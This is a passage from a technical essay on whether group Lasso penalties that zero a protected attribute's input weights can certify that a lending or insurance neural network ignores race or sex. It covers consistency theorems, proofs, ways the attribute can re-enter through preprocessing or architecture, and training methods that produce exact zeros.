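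If A has a true weight of 0.5, its multiplier settles near 2 instead. At λ = 0.001, its threshold is then about 0.002, far below its covariance with the errors, which is about 0.14, so the second fit keeps A. If A is irrelevant, its threshold would be about 0.05, several times the covariance that noise and shrinkage would produce, so the second fit would drop it. A zero from this procedure is therefore some evidence about A, unlike a zero from a multiplier the lender chose.

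Bach proves that the adaptive group Lasso is consistent for both selection and estimation, and the only condition on the correlations is that the covariance matrix is invertible. With γ = 1, the penalty strength must fall faster than 1/√n but more slowly than 1/n. In large samples, the weights on the relevant groups are as accurate as if the modeler had known which groups to include.

The proof requires the multiplier for an irrelevant group to grow without limit. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (2026) studies an irrelevant input that, like A, correlates with several relevant ones. If the multipliers converge to finite values, the adaptive Lasso still needs a correlation condition, though with different numbers. The obstacle can disappear when the first fit sends the irrelevant input's weight to zero and its multiplier to infinity.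 A first fit that keeps giving A a sizeable weight would not remove the obstacle.

The correlation condition is a weakness of the group Lasso itself, since much simpler methods avoid it. Bach points out that one can run ordinary least squares and drop every group whose weight vector is shorter than a suitable cutoff. This method is also consistent without any condition on the correlations. However, the modeler has to choose the cutoff, and least squares needs more records than input columns. Its estimates also become unstable as the number of columns approaches the number of records.

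### Many groups and weak effects

Many applications have more groups than records, as when geneticists measure thousands of genes in a few hundred patients. Having many inputs also makes accidental correlations more likely. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, simulated 1,000 and 10,000 independent inputs with 50 observations. In samples like these, a couple of unrelated inputs can closely approximate any given input by chance, so the irrepresentable condition is hard to satisfy.

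In *Consistent group selection in high-dimensional linear regression*, Wei and Huang (2010) allow more groups than records and replace the irrepresentable condition with limits on how close any small set of columns can come to being linearly dependent. Under these limits, with probability tending to one, the group Lasso keeps every group with a strong enough effect, and the number it keeps is at most a constant times the number of relevant groups. In the most favorable case, with groups of equal size and uncorrelated columns, the constant is 6. The actual number may be smaller, but a bound that allows five irrelevant groups for every relevant one is little help in deciding whether a particular input belongs in the model.

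Wei and Huang then use the group Lasso as the first fit for the adaptive group Lasso, and prove that the second fit is selection consistent. The number of irrelevant groups may grow exponentially in a power of n, but the fifth power of the number of relevant groups must stay small compared with n.

In their method, if the first fit sets a group to zero, the group's multiplier in the second fit is infinite, so the group must stay at zero. This matters for protected attributes because the second fit cannot restore race if the first fit drops it by mistake. *Specification LASSO and a Flexible Characteristics-Based Asset Pricing Model* (2026) uses the same rule in finance.

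All these results need a minimum signal, because no method can reliably tell a very small effect from none. *Network Granger Causality with Inherent Grouping Structure* (Basu, Shojaie and Michailidis, 2012) gives a theorem that holds at a finite sample size, so we can use it for a rough calculation. Suppose a lender has 40,000 records and 300 single-column inputs, and that each input and the noise have variance 1. Ten of the inputs are relevant and uncorrelated with one another, and c_i is below 0.8 for every irrelevant input, whatever the signs of the relevant weights. To exclude all the irrelevant inputs with a probability of at least 98.7%, the theorem requires a λ of about 0.21. The group Lasso is then guaranteed to keep a relevant input only if the input's true weight is above about 0.71.

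The guarantee is conservative, and the group Lasso would keep many weaker inputs. But it would almost certainly drop a relevant input with a weight of 0.15, because the input's covariance with the errors would be below λ. If the input is an attribute that splits the population in half, a weight of 0.15 means a gap between the halves of 0.3 noise standard deviations, other things being equal. A lender might well consider that gap important.

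When an attribute has several columns, Gauraha and Parui's *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2016) requires only that one weight in each relevant group be large enough. Newer methods still need a minimum signal. The group-selection result in *A Unified Descriptive-Complexity Framework for Model Selection under Correlated Designs* (2026) requires that leaving out relevant groups worsen the fit by at least an amount that depends on the sample size and the number of groups.

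The adaptive version's advantage can also be small in practice. Basu and colleagues simulated networks of 200 time series and tried to recover which series helped predict which others. With 160 samples, 78% of the links the group Lasso found were real, compared with 81% for the adaptive version, and both found 84% of the real links. With 60 samples, the group Lasso found 41% of the real links and the adaptive version 40%.

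Modelers usually choose the λ that predicts best on held-out records, which causes a further problem. Earlier research found that the ordinary Lasso is not selection consistent when λ minimizes prediction error. *A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) suggests that the group Lasso probably behaves similarly and keeps too many groups. The best λ for prediction is often small, because a large one shrinks the useful weights too much, but a small λ also lets useless groups in. A lender who tunes a model for accuracy should therefore not expect the group Lasso to remove an irrelevant attribute, even when the correlations are weak.

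### An attribute that predicts the outcome stays in

Selection consistency is a guarantee about the true weights, which here are the weights of the best linear predictor. An attribute can have a true weight of zero and still matter. Suppose an input X raises the outcome in one racial group and lowers it by the same amount in another, the two groups are equally large, and X averages zero in both. The two effects cancel, so the best linear predictor gives both X and race a weight of zero. A consistent procedure would drop both inputs, although together they predict the outcome well.

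If the attribute has a nonzero weight in the best linear predictor, a consistent procedure keeps it once there are enough data. In the insurance example, suppose the accident rate includes some noise, as Bach's theorems require, and λ equals n^(−1/4), which falls to zero more slowly than 1/√n. With 10,000 records, λ is 0.1 and race is still out of the model, apart from sampling error. With 160,000 records, λ is 0.05 and race is in the model at about half its true weight of −1. The weight approaches −1 as the insurer collects more data.

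## What does a zeroed input group prove about a trained network?

Bach's theorems describe how the group Lasso behaves as the amount of data grows, but an auditor usually has a single trained network in which every weight on race is zero. If race can enter the network only through those weights, the output cannot depend on race.

### The proof

We earlier wrote a network as f(x) = g(Wx + b), where g stands for everything after the first layer's sums. Now let a be the list of values in the protected attribute's input group, and let x hold only the other inputs. The first-layer weights split into W_A and W_X:

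f(a, x) = g(W_A a + W_X x + b).

If W_A = 0, then W_A a is a list of zeros whatever a is, so

f(a, x) = g(W_X x + b) = f(a′, x)

for every x and any two values a and a′. This is functional independence.

The proof requires only that g is a function of the first layer's sums, so g can have any number of layers and multiply its units together in any way. Dinh and Ho use the same fact in one step of their theory, where they argue that a network matching the true function cannot have all-zero weights on an input that the function depends on. In their networks, each layer may take the outputs of all earlier hidden layers, but the raw inputs must enter only through the first. Their theory requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but this step also works for ReLU.

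The proof also doesn't depend on the data, the training algorithm or the sample size, so it would hold even if the lender had set the weights by hand.

As an example, take a network with three inputs: income, debt, and sex coded as 0 or 1.

- h₁ = ReLU(income − debt + 0 × sex)
- h₂ = ReLU(debt + 0 × sex − 0.5)
- k = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)
- score = 0.2 + 0.5k

An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 has h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0.5 and k = 1, so the score is 0.7 for either sex. If we replaced k with the product h₁ × h₂, both sexes would still get the same score.

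Changing the weight on sex in h₁ from 0 to 0.4 makes the same applicant score 0.7 when sex is 0 and 0.9 when it is 1. But someone with an income of 1 and a debt of 2 scores 0.2 either way, because k is zero in both cases. This single change therefore makes the effect of sex depend on income and debt. A linear model needs a separate column for an interaction between sex and income, and that column can keep its weight when the weight on sex is zero. In a network without such columns, sex enters only through W_A, so zeroing W_A removes every interaction with sex.

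*FairQuant* (2024) describes a method that tries to prove the same property for networks in general by checking whether flipping the protected attribute can ever change the output. This analysis becomes harder as the network and the number of inputs grow. With a zeroed group, the auditor only has to read the numbers in W_A.

### Ways around the zero

The proof assumes that A reaches the network only through W_A and that the applicants being compared have identical other inputs. Either assumption can fail in a real system, and the lender may also use A after the network produces its score.

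Some networks have skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc et al., 2016) describes a design that adds the output of a linear model to that of a deep network, and which was used to recommend apps on Google Play. The linear part can take raw inputs directly, so an input with zero weights in the deep part can still affect the result. If we add 0.1 × sex to the score in the three-input example, the first applicant's score rises from 0.7 to 0.8 when sex changes from 0 to 1, even though W_A is zero. *LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan et al., 2019) also connects every input directly to the output. Skip connections that start from a hidden layer are harmless if W_A = 0, because no hidden unit receives A.

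Separate embeddings can cause a similar problem. An embedding is a short list of numbers that a network learns for each category, to use in place of one-hot columns. Cheng and colleagues' system joins the embeddings into one long list and feeds it to the first ReLU layer, so zeroing the weights on the numbers for sex would disconnect sex from the deep part. But *TabTransformer* (2020) describes a network that first passes the embeddings through layers that update each one using the others. The embedding for occupation may carry information about sex by the time it reaches the first ordinary layer, so zeroing that layer's weights on the embedding for sex would not guarantee that the network ignores sex. One way to guarantee it would be to give every category of sex the same embedding, provided that sex enters nowhere else.

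Lenders can also build other inputs from A. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a column that is 1 only for women whose language is English. If a credit model has a column for age × sex with a weight of 0.01 in some hidden unit, changing the sex of a 40-year-old changes the unit's sum by 0.4, even if the weights on sex itself are zero. The proof still applies to this network, but it holds age × sex fixed while sex changes, and for a real applicant the two change together. The auditor therefore has to check that the weights on these columns are also zero, as with the columns that combine race and sex.

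Missing values are easier to overlook. Many modelers replace a missing value with the average for the person's group. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) examines this practice in medical data. Suppose the applicant with a debt of 1 leaves income blank, and the lender fills in 3 if sex is 0 and 2 if it is 1. The network then gives scores of 0.7 and 0.2, respectively. The lender may not have chosen this deliberately. By default, scikit-learn's *IterativeImputer*, a standard tool, estimates each incomplete column from all the others, so sex can affect the filled-in values if it is one of the columns. An auditor who tests only complete applications would miss this effect.

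The documentation may not help either. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of machine-learning papers on clinical applications in which 65% mentioned missing data, but only 24% analyzed how their handling of it affected their conclusions. Modelers use group averages to make the filled-in values more accurate for each group, but Jeanselme and colleagues show that this can make them less accurate for a marginalized group.

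Normalization across a person's inputs also mixes A into the other columns. scikit-learn's *Normalizer* divides each row of data by its length. In its documentation, the row (4, 1, 2, 2) has length 5 and becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4). If the second entry were sex, changing it from 1 to 0 would make the first entry about 0.816 instead of 0.8. Layer normalization, defined in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), subtracts the mean of one person's values and divides by their standard deviation. This would be harmless after the first layer, but if the three-input network applied it to its raw inputs, changing sex from 0 to 1 would move the first applicant's income from 1.34 to 1.41 and debt from −0.27 to −0.71.

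Even if the network ignores A, the rule that turns its score into a decision can use A. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) propose setting a different threshold for each group so that, for example, people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. They leave the trained model unchanged and use only its score and A to make the decision. With thresholds of 0.6 for one sex and 0.75 for the other, a lender would approve an applicant of the first sex with a score of 0.7 and reject an applicant of the other with the same score.

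### What an auditor has to inspect

An auditor therefore has to follow A from the application form to the final decision, which means inspecting

- the code that prepares the inputs, to find every column whose value can depend on the applicant's A
- the network's architecture, to find every place where those columns enter
- the stored weights at each of those places, since a displayed 0.0000 may be a rounded 0.00003
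- the rule that turns the score into a decision.

Changing A cannot change the decision if A affects none of the other inputs, all the weights leaving A are zero, and the decision rule uses only the score.

Constants the lender calculated from past records are not a problem, even if those records included A. For example, a lender may replace every missing income with the average income of all past borrowers. That average depends on how many men and women were in the data, but not on the applicant's sex.

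The auditor needs to see the weights, which the lender may want to keep secret. *FairProof* (2024) addresses this conflict for a different kind of fairness certificate. The model's owner calculates the certificate from the weights, and the user can verify it without learning the model. Each of its certificates covers one person's query, whereas W_A = 0 covers every applicant. A lender could in principle disclose only W_A and the architecture, if the auditor could confirm that W_A came from the network in use.

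Retraining voids the certificate because it changes the weights. Suppose W_A is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to W_A has norm 0.02, and the learning rate is 0.1. One ordinary gradient step without the penalty gives W_A a norm of 0.002, which reconnects the network to A. With the group Lasso's proximal step, W_A stays at zero only while the gradient's norm doesn't exceed a threshold set by the penalty, and new loan records can raise the norm above that threshold.

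This matters because companies may retrain often. Cheng and colleagues retrained their model whenever a new set of data arrived, starting from the old model's embeddings and linear weights to save time. They compared each new model's quality with the previous one's before using it. A lender with a similar routine could have the software check W_A during that comparison. A change to the input code or the decision rule also requires a new inspection, even if the weights stay the same.

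### Deleting the column gives the same certificate

If a lender deletes A before training, the network has the form g(W_X x + b), which is also the form of the larger network when W_A = 0. Scardapane and colleagues describe removing an input unit as equivalent to deleting the input. So the two methods prove the same thing about the network, and neither rules out A influencing the output by other routes. For example, a lender can delete the sex column and still use sex to fill in missing incomes.

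The lender can also remove the zeroed column after training without changing any score. This has the small practical benefit of avoiding an error when the entry for sex is missing. If the software records the missing entry as "not a number", multiplying it by zero also gives "not a number" in standard computer arithmetic, and the whole score may be lost.

The two methods are also closely related during training. Let θ stand for all the weights and biases outside W_A, and let P(θ) be any penalties on them. Training with A minimizes

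L(W_A, θ) + λ × d_A × ‖W_A‖ + P(θ),

where L is the loss. Training without A minimizes L(0, θ) + P(θ), because a network with W_A = 0 gives the same outputs as one without the column.

Training algorithms are designed to reach a stationary point, where the weights satisfy the slope conditions for a minimum. Suppose training with A reaches one where W_A = 0. The conditions on θ involve only the slopes of L(0, θ) + P(θ), so θ is also a stationary point of training without A. If the column were deleted and training continued with exact gradients, the remaining weights would not change.

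For the converse, take a network trained without A and attach a column of zero weights for it. The conditions on θ still hold. What remains is the earlier condition for a group to stay at zero, where G is the gradient of the loss for W_A:

‖G‖ ≤ λ × d_A.

So the enlarged network is a stationary point under the group Lasso if and only if this inequality holds. The argument requires the loss to have a gradient at these weights. In a ReLU network, it may not have one if some unit's sum is exactly zero for a training record.

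In the insurance example, the group Lasso dropped race at λ = 0.1, and a Lasso fit without race gives X the same weight, 0.4. At λ = 0.05, the fit without race gives X a weight of about 0.49. The gradient for race is then about 0.12, which is above the threshold, so the group Lasso kept race.

That loss is bowl-shaped, so each problem has one best solution, whereas a network's loss can have many stationary points. If A had nonzero weights early in training, it may have influenced which one the other weights reached. The two methods can therefore produce different networks from the same data, although both networks ignore A.

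### What the gradient adds

Deleting a column gives no information about whether the model would have used it. But if the group Lasso zeroes A's weights at a stationary point, ‖G‖ is at most λ × d_A, so a small weight on A would improve the fit little, if at all. A lender who deleted the column but still has A recorded for the training data can get the same information by adding zero weights for A and calculating G once.

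In a linear model with a constant, if A is 0 for half the borrowers and 1 for the other half, the size of G is a quarter of the difference between the two halves' average prediction errors. If d_A = 1, the group Lasso can drop A only when this difference is at most 4λ. In the insurance example at λ = 0.1, the model overpredicts accidents for one racial group by 0.4 relative to the other, which is exactly that limit. A regulator might find this difference more useful than knowing that A's weight is zero.

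In a network, G has one entry for each pair of a hidden unit and a column of A. With half the average squared error as the loss, each entry is the negative of the average, over the training records, of the prediction error times the output's sensitivity to that unit's sum times the value of A. G can therefore reveal interactions that a covariance would miss. Suppose A is coded as −1 or 1, and the prediction error is 0.2A for people with high incomes and −0.2A for an equal number with low incomes. If A is evenly split within each income group, its overall covariance with the errors is zero. But a hidden unit that is active only for high incomes, where the output's sensitivity to it is 1, has a gradient of −0.1. If no hidden unit separates the two income groups, G may not reveal the interaction.

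Researchers already use this gradient to decide which inputs to add. *Grafting* (Perkins, Lacker and Theiler, 2003) starts with almost all weights at zero. At each step, it frees the zero weight with the steepest slope and retrains the weights freed so far. Under the Lasso penalty, it stops when no excluded weight has a slope above λ. The paper applies this method to both linear models and neural networks. *ENNS* (Yang and Maiti, 2021) describes a related method, deep neural pursuit, which adds a whole input at a time. It trains the network with the excluded inputs' first-layer weights held at zero, calculates the length of G for each excluded input, and adds the input with the longest G. Yang and Maiti find that this works well at first but becomes less likely to choose a relevant input as more relevant inputs enter the model.

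The gradient is only a local measure of the gain. In the insurance example without any penalty, the best model without race gives X a weight of 4/7 and has a loss of 1/14, or about 0.071. The gradient for race is 1/7. Fitting only the weight on race and the constant then lowers the loss by about 0.041, while also refitting the weight on X lowers it to zero. Perkins and colleagues similarly say that the weight with the steepest slope, which their method picks, is not guaranteed to be the best one to add, but that trying each weight in turn would be much slower.

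The size of G also depends on the units of the inputs. If the lender coded sex as 0 and 100 instead of 0 and 1, the gradient would be 100 times as large. Perkins and colleagues therefore rescale every input to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before comparing slopes.

The size of the gradient also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. Luo and Halabi point out that one can shrink all the input-layer weights and enlarge later ones without changing the output, a property called scaling symmetry in ReLU networks. In the three-input example, we could divide all the first-layer weights and biases by 10 and multiply the next layer's weights on h₁ and h₂ by 10. Every score would stay the same, but the gradient for sex would be 10 times as long, because any new weight on sex would have 10 times the effect. A lender could do the reverse to shrink the gradient. The squared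 penalty that Feng and Simon put on later layers limits this rescaling, but G still depends on that penalty's strength. A gradient of 0.02 therefore means little on its own. A more direct check is to retrain the network with A and compare the two versions' accuracy on held-out records.

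## Does training actually produce exact zeros?

The certificate requires weights that are exactly zero, but the usual way of training with a group Lasso penalty does not produce them. Most programmers add the penalty to the loss and take ordinary gradient steps on the total. This makes some groups of weights tiny but not zero, so their inputs stay connected.

### Why gradient steps miss zero

The slope of the group Lasso penalty is the same however short a group is, so the penalty moves the group a fixed distance toward zero in each gradient step. This distance is the learning rate times λ times the group's multiplier. Suppose it is 0.05, the group has length 0.02, and the loss has no slope. The first step carries the group past zero to a length of 0.03 on the other side. The next step brings it back to 0.02, and the group keeps alternating between these two points. A proximal step with the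 same settings sets the group to exactly zero, because the group's length is below the step's threshold of 0.05.

Gradient training would not even keep a group at zero if it started there. The penalty has no unique slope at zero, so software has to choose one. According to Scardapane and colleagues, libraries built on the Theano framework use zero. The penalty then does not hold the group at zero, and any nonzero slope in the loss moves it away.

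*GD doesn't make the cut* (Kumar, 2024) studies the simplest case, an ordinary Lasso penalty with no loss term. With random starting weights and a constant learning rate, the probability that any weight ever lands exactly on zero is zero. Each weight ends up alternating between two values that differ by the learning rate times the penalty strength λ, so a stronger penalty can leave larger weights. In Kumar's example, two weights start at 0.5053 and the learning rate is 0.01. With λ = 1, they end up alternating between 0.0053 and −0.0047. With λ = 100, they alternate between 0.5053 and −0.4947. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 with λ = 1 brings the two values closer to zero, at 0.0003 and −0.0007, but the weights still never reach it.

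Kumar found the same pattern when retraining VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, with a Lasso penalty. Under plain gradient descent with a weak penalty, more than 90% of the weights ended up smaller than 0.00001, but with a penalty at least 1,000 times stronger, fewer than 0.2% did. The number of tiny weights also varied with the starting weights and the order of the training data, so it is a poor guide to how many weights the network needs.

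Some programmers smooth the penalty instead, replacing ‖w‖ with √(‖w‖² + ε) for a small ε. This makes the slope well defined everywhere, but it also removes the corner that made zero the best value. In the earlier example, the loss fell by 0.01 for each unit a group moved from zero, and the group Lasso with λ = 0.6 kept the group at zero. With the smoothed penalty and ε = 0.000001, the group's best length is about 0.000017 rather than zero.

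### Proximal steps with Adam

The proximal step solves this problem, but the version described earlier assumes that every weight has the same learning rate. Many networks are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Adam also uses momentum, following an average of recent gradients instead of the latest one.

*Flexible, Non-Parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (Allerbo and Jörnsten, 2020) avoids the conflict by training in three stages. The first stage uses Adam with no penalty. The second adds an adaptive Lasso penalty and continues with Adam, which leaves some weights close to zero. The third recalculates the penalty multipliers from the current weights and switches to plain proximal steps, with the learning rate and λ both set to 0.00001. The penalty on each weight is divided by the square of its current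 value, so a weight of 0.0001 has a threshold of 0.01 and becomes exactly zero in one step, while a weight of 0.5 has a threshold of only 0.0000000004. In a test with five inputs, one of them irrelevant, the method disconnected the irrelevant input in all 50 runs.

*A General Family of Stochastic Proximal Gradient Methods for Deep Learning* (Yun, Lozano and Yang, 2020) instead adapts the proximal step to Adam. Its method, ProxGen, divides each weight's threshold by the same running average that Adam uses for its step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01 for a weight whose gradients are typically about 0.01, and 0.0001 for one whose gradients are about 1.

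A small change to such an algorithm can prevent exact zeros. An earlier method, Prox-SGD, computes the proximal step but moves the weights only part of the way to its result. If the target is zero and the learning rate is 0.001, each step shrinks the weight by 0.1%, so it never reaches zero. Yun and colleagues compared Prox-SGD with ProxGen on a Lasso problem with 500 weights, of which 10 should be nonzero. Prox-SGD produced no exact zeros when the weights started at random values. When they started at zero, it left them all at zero, including the 10 that should be nonzero. ProxGen found the correct 10 from both starting points.

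Yun and colleagues prove that ProxGen approaches a stationary point, on average over the randomness in training, if the loss is smooth and the batches of training data are large enough. The proof doesn't establish which weights will be zero or whether the solution is the best one. It also doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose loss is not smooth, although ProxGen worked well on them in the experiments. Kumar similarly objects that thresholding methods in general yield zeros but not optimal solutions. Whether the solution is optimal matters for accuracy but not for the certificate.

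ProxGen's published formulas are for single weights, and Yun and colleagues leave efficient versions for groups to future work. The difficulty is that the weights in a group no longer shrink by the same proportion. If cᵢ is the running average for weight i, the step has to minimize

½ × (sum of cᵢ(wᵢ − uᵢ)²) + m‖w‖,

where u is the list of weights after Adam's step and m is the learning rate times λ times the multiplier. Checking for zero is still easy, since the whole group becomes zero if the list of products cᵢuᵢ has length m or less. Otherwise the program has to search numerically for the new length.

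A programmer might skip this and apply the ordinary group threshold after an Adam step. Because Adam rescales the gradient, the resulting zeros would no longer imply that ‖G‖ ≤ λ × d_A, and we could infer less from them about how much the attribute would have improved the fit. A simple alternative is to use Adam for the later layers and plain proximal steps for the first layer.

### Replacing the corner with a product

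*spred* (Ziyin and Wang, 2023) gets close to the same solutions with ordinary gradient steps. It replaces each group's weights w with a product u × v, where u is a single number and v is a vector with as many entries as w, and adds a squared penalty on both factors, κ(u² + ‖v‖²).

This penalty is the group Lasso in another form. The sum u² + ‖v‖² is at least 2|u|‖v‖ = 2‖w‖, and it reaches this minimum when |u| = ‖v‖. The smallest penalty for a given w is therefore 2κ‖w‖. For example, the weights (3, 4) have length 5, so the penalty is smallest when u and v each have length √5. It is then κ(5 + 5) = 10κ, which equals 2κ × 5.

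For single weights, Ziyin and Wang prove that every local minimum of the rewritten problem corresponds to a local minimum of the Lasso problem, and vice versa, so the rewriting neither adds nor removes bad local minima. For groups, their theorem covers only the global minimum.

These theorems locate the minima but don't show whether training reaches them exactly. If the loss gradient is zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and κ is 0.05, each step multiplies both factors by 0.99. A group's length then shrinks by about 2% per step, so a group of length 5 takes 424 steps to fall below 0.001 and keeps shrinking until the computer rounds it to zero. To save time, Ziyin and Wang suggest stopping earlier and removing weights below a cutoff of about 0.000001 for linear models and 0.001 for networks.

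On Lasso problems with a known exact solution, spred matched that solution at every penalty strength tested, while gradient descent on the original penalty never produced a sparse solution. Ziyin and Wang also used spred to select genes for diagnosing disease, on datasets averaging about 300 samples and 40,000 measurements. They multiplied each input by its u before passing it to both a linear model and a network, so u = 0 removes the input from both. On one breast cancer dataset, this combination was 31% accurate, compared with 15% for a network trained by gradient descent on the Lasso penalty.

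Starting both factors at zero would disconnect an input permanently. Each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so both stay at zero however useful the input is. Like zeros from a multiplier the lender chose, these zeros would not be evidence that race was irrelevant.

### Cutting off small weights

Scardapane and colleagues trained their networks with Adam and then set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. These zeros are valid, but the trimmed network computes a different function from the trained one, so the lender has to measure its accuracy again on held-out records. The certificate covers only the trimmed network, so the lender must use that version.

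At a stationary point, the slope of the training loss for a nonzero group has length λ × d, where d is the group's multiplier. Trimming a short group of length c therefore raises the loss by about λ × d × c. With λ = 0.05 and d = 1, trimming a group of length 0.02 raises it by about 0.001. Ziyin and Wang give a similar estimate for single weights. Our estimate does not hold for weights that were still fluctuating around zero when training stopped. It is also an average over all training records, so it can be small even when trimming causes large changes for a few applicants.

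The cutoff should apply to the norm of the whole group. If race has 200 first-layer weights, 199 equal to 0.0009 and one equal to 0.0011, a cutoff of 0.001 on individual weights removes the 199 but leaves race connected through the remaining one.

The inputs' units of measurement matter too. With a weight of 0.0009 on age in years, the difference between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old changes a hidden unit's sum by 0.036. The same weight on an income of $40,000 adds 36. Rescaling the inputs before training removes this problem, but small weights can still matter because later layers can amplify their effect.

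### Small weights with large effects

The scaling symmetry that let a lender shrink the gradient with respect to sex can also make the weights on an influential input tiny. This symmetry holds because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

Take the three-input network again, in the version where sex has a weight of 0.4 in the first hidden unit. If we divide the first-layer weights and biases by 1,000 and multiply the next layer's weights by 1,000, it becomes

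- h₁ = ReLU(0.001 × income − 0.001 × debt + 0.0004 × sex)
- h₂ = ReLU(0.001 × debt − 0.0005)
- k = ReLU(1,000h₁ − 2,000h₂)
- score = 0.2 + 0.5k

An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 still scores 0.7 when sex is 0 and 0.9 when it is 1, even though the group Lasso penalty on sex has fallen from 0.4λ to 0.0004λ. So a small norm does not mean the input has a small influence. An exact zero is different because it stays zero when divided or multiplied by 1,000.

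Careless trimming can also remove parameters that affect the score. In this network, a cutoff of 0.001 removes the weight on sex, as intended, but it also removes the bias of −0.0005. The trimmed network ignores sex, but the applicant's score falls to 0.2 for both sexes, much lower than before.

The symmetry also weakens the penalty during training. If the loss penalizes only the first layer, training can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the network's output or setting any group to zero. Feng and Simon, Luo and Halabi, and Zou and Tian all also control the later weights.

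With one hidden layer, we can work out how strong the combined penalty really is. Let P be the sum of the groups' lengths, each times its multiplier, and let Q be the sum of the squared weights from the hidden units to the output. The loss includes λP + (γ/2)Q, where γ sets the strength of the squared penalty, and there is no penalty on the biases. If we multiply the first layer's weights and biases by c and divide the output weights by c, the predictions stay the same and the penalties become

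λPc + γQ/(2c²).

The slope of this expression with respect to c is λP − γQ/c³, which is zero when c³ = γQ/(λP). At that value the second term is half the first, so the total is 1.5 × λPc. Substituting for c gives the effective penalty:

1.5 × γ^(1/3) × (λP)^(2/3) × Q^(1/3).

For example, let λ = 0.1, P = 8, γ = 0.01 and Q = 10. The penalties total 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. Setting c = 0.5 minimizes the total by halving the first-layer weights and doubling the output weights. The total falls to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 without changing any prediction.

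The strength of the group Lasso therefore depends on γ as well as λ. Dividing γ by 8 halves the effective penalty, and multiplying λ by 8 only quadruples it. If γ is zero, the effective penalty is zero whatever λ is. A lender who discloses λ but not γ therefore reveals little about how strongly training pushed the weights on race toward zero.

The effective penalty still has a corner at zero as long as some other group is nonzero and γ is positive. As a group's length increases from zero, the effective penalty rises at a rate of λ × c × d, which is half of λ × d in the example. The penalty can still produce exact zeros, but the optimizer needs a proximal step or something equivalent to reach them.

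The symmetry is not exact for smooth activation functions such as tanh. But tanh is almost linear near zero, as Allerbo and Jörnsten point out, so a tanh network can still pass on a roughly linear effect through tiny first-layer weights and large later ones.

### LassoNet's skip connection

LassoNet, the method of Lemhadri and colleagues, uses a single number to control whether an input enters the network. Each input j's direct connection to the output has a weight θⱼ, so the prediction is the sum of a linear model and an ordinary network. The Lasso penalty applies only to these skip weights. The first-layer weights have to satisfy a constraint instead:

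|Wⱼₖ| ≤ M × |θⱼ| for every hidden unit k.

If θⱼ is zero, every first-layer weight on input j must be zero, so the input is disconnected from both parts of the model. The constant M limits how large the first-layer weights can be relative to the skip weight. At M = 0, the model is an ordinary Lasso regression. Lemhadri and colleagues use M = 10 by default.

Training alternates between an ordinary gradient step and a proximal step. For each input, the proximal step chooses a new skip weight and new first-layer weights that satisfy the constraint, balancing closeness to the current weights against the penalty. Suppose an input has a skip weight of 0.5 and first-layer weights of 0.3 and 0.4, with M = 1 and a threshold of 0.6 (the learning rate times λ). The proximal step changes all three weights to 0.2.

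We can also derive when all of them become zero. Moving the skip weight a small distance t from zero allows each first-layer weight to move by up to M × t. This lowers the objective only if the size of the current skip weight, plus M times the summed sizes of the current first-layer weights, exceeds the threshold. In the example, where M = 1, this total is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2, so any threshold of 1.2 or more gives exact zeros. With M = 10 the total would be 7.5, so a larger M makes an input harder to remove.

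Lemhadri and colleagues first train the network with all its inputs, then raise λ in small steps until no inputs are left. A lender using this method could keep raising λ until race dropped out, though useful inputs might drop out first. In a test on house prices, they added 13 columns of random noise to a dataset with 13 real inputs. In the model with the lowest test error, 12 real inputs and one noise column remained, and the other real input had an exact zero.

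When a protected attribute such as race is encoded in several columns, the basic method gives each column its own skip weight, and all of them must be zero to certify that the network ignores race. Lemhadri and colleagues also describe a group version, but it groups the skip weights from one input to several outputs, not those from several columns. Some models built on LassoNet also have more than one skip weight per input. *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (Lei, Zhang and Cao, 2026) uses one branch for a person's starting level and another for the rate of change, and it drops an input only if its skip weights in both branches are zero.

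A small skip weight, like a small group norm, does not show that the network ignores an input. In a ReLU network, later layers can amplify the small first-layer weights that the constraint still allows. Lemhadri and colleagues do not penalize the later layers, so the constraint reliably limits an input's influence only when the skip weight is exactly zero.

### Stochastic gates

Another approach is to multiply inputs or weights by stochastic gates, which are random numbers that are sometimes exactly zero. Training adjusts the probability that each gate is open (nonzero), and the penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates. Unlike the group Lasso penalty, this penalty does not depend on the size of the weights, so the network cannot reduce it by shrinking one layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's.

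Yun and colleagues compared ProxGen with a method of this kind that has a gate for every weight. On two image-recognition networks, ProxGen with a penalty on the number of nonzero weights was much more accurate. They suggest that the gates made training harder by doubling the number of values to learn. Gates on whole inputs would add far fewer values, so this result may not apply to choosing inputs.

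To certify that the network ignores sex, the lender has to replace the random gate for sex with a fixed value of exactly zero before using the network. If the gate stays random and is open 1% of the time, about 400 of 40,000 applicants will receive a score that can depend on their sex. If race has several columns, they should share one gate, or all of their gates must be fixed at zero. As with a cutoff, fixing the gates changes the network, so the lender has to measure its accuracy again.

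## If the weights are not zero, can the network still be certified?

Few networks have weights of exactly zero unless someone trained them to, so an auditor will usually find nonzero weights on race. These don't prove that the network uses race, because they may have no effect on the score, or too small an effect to change any decision. Proving either takes more work than checking that the weights are zero, and the resulting guarantee is usually weaker.

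### Nonzero weights that do nothing

Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(income + 2 × sex), and the output layer multiplies one by 3 and the other by −3. For an applicant with an income of 3, each unit outputs 3 if sex is 0 and 5 if it is 1. Their contributions to the score are 9 and −9 in the first case and 15 and −15 in the second, so they always cancel.

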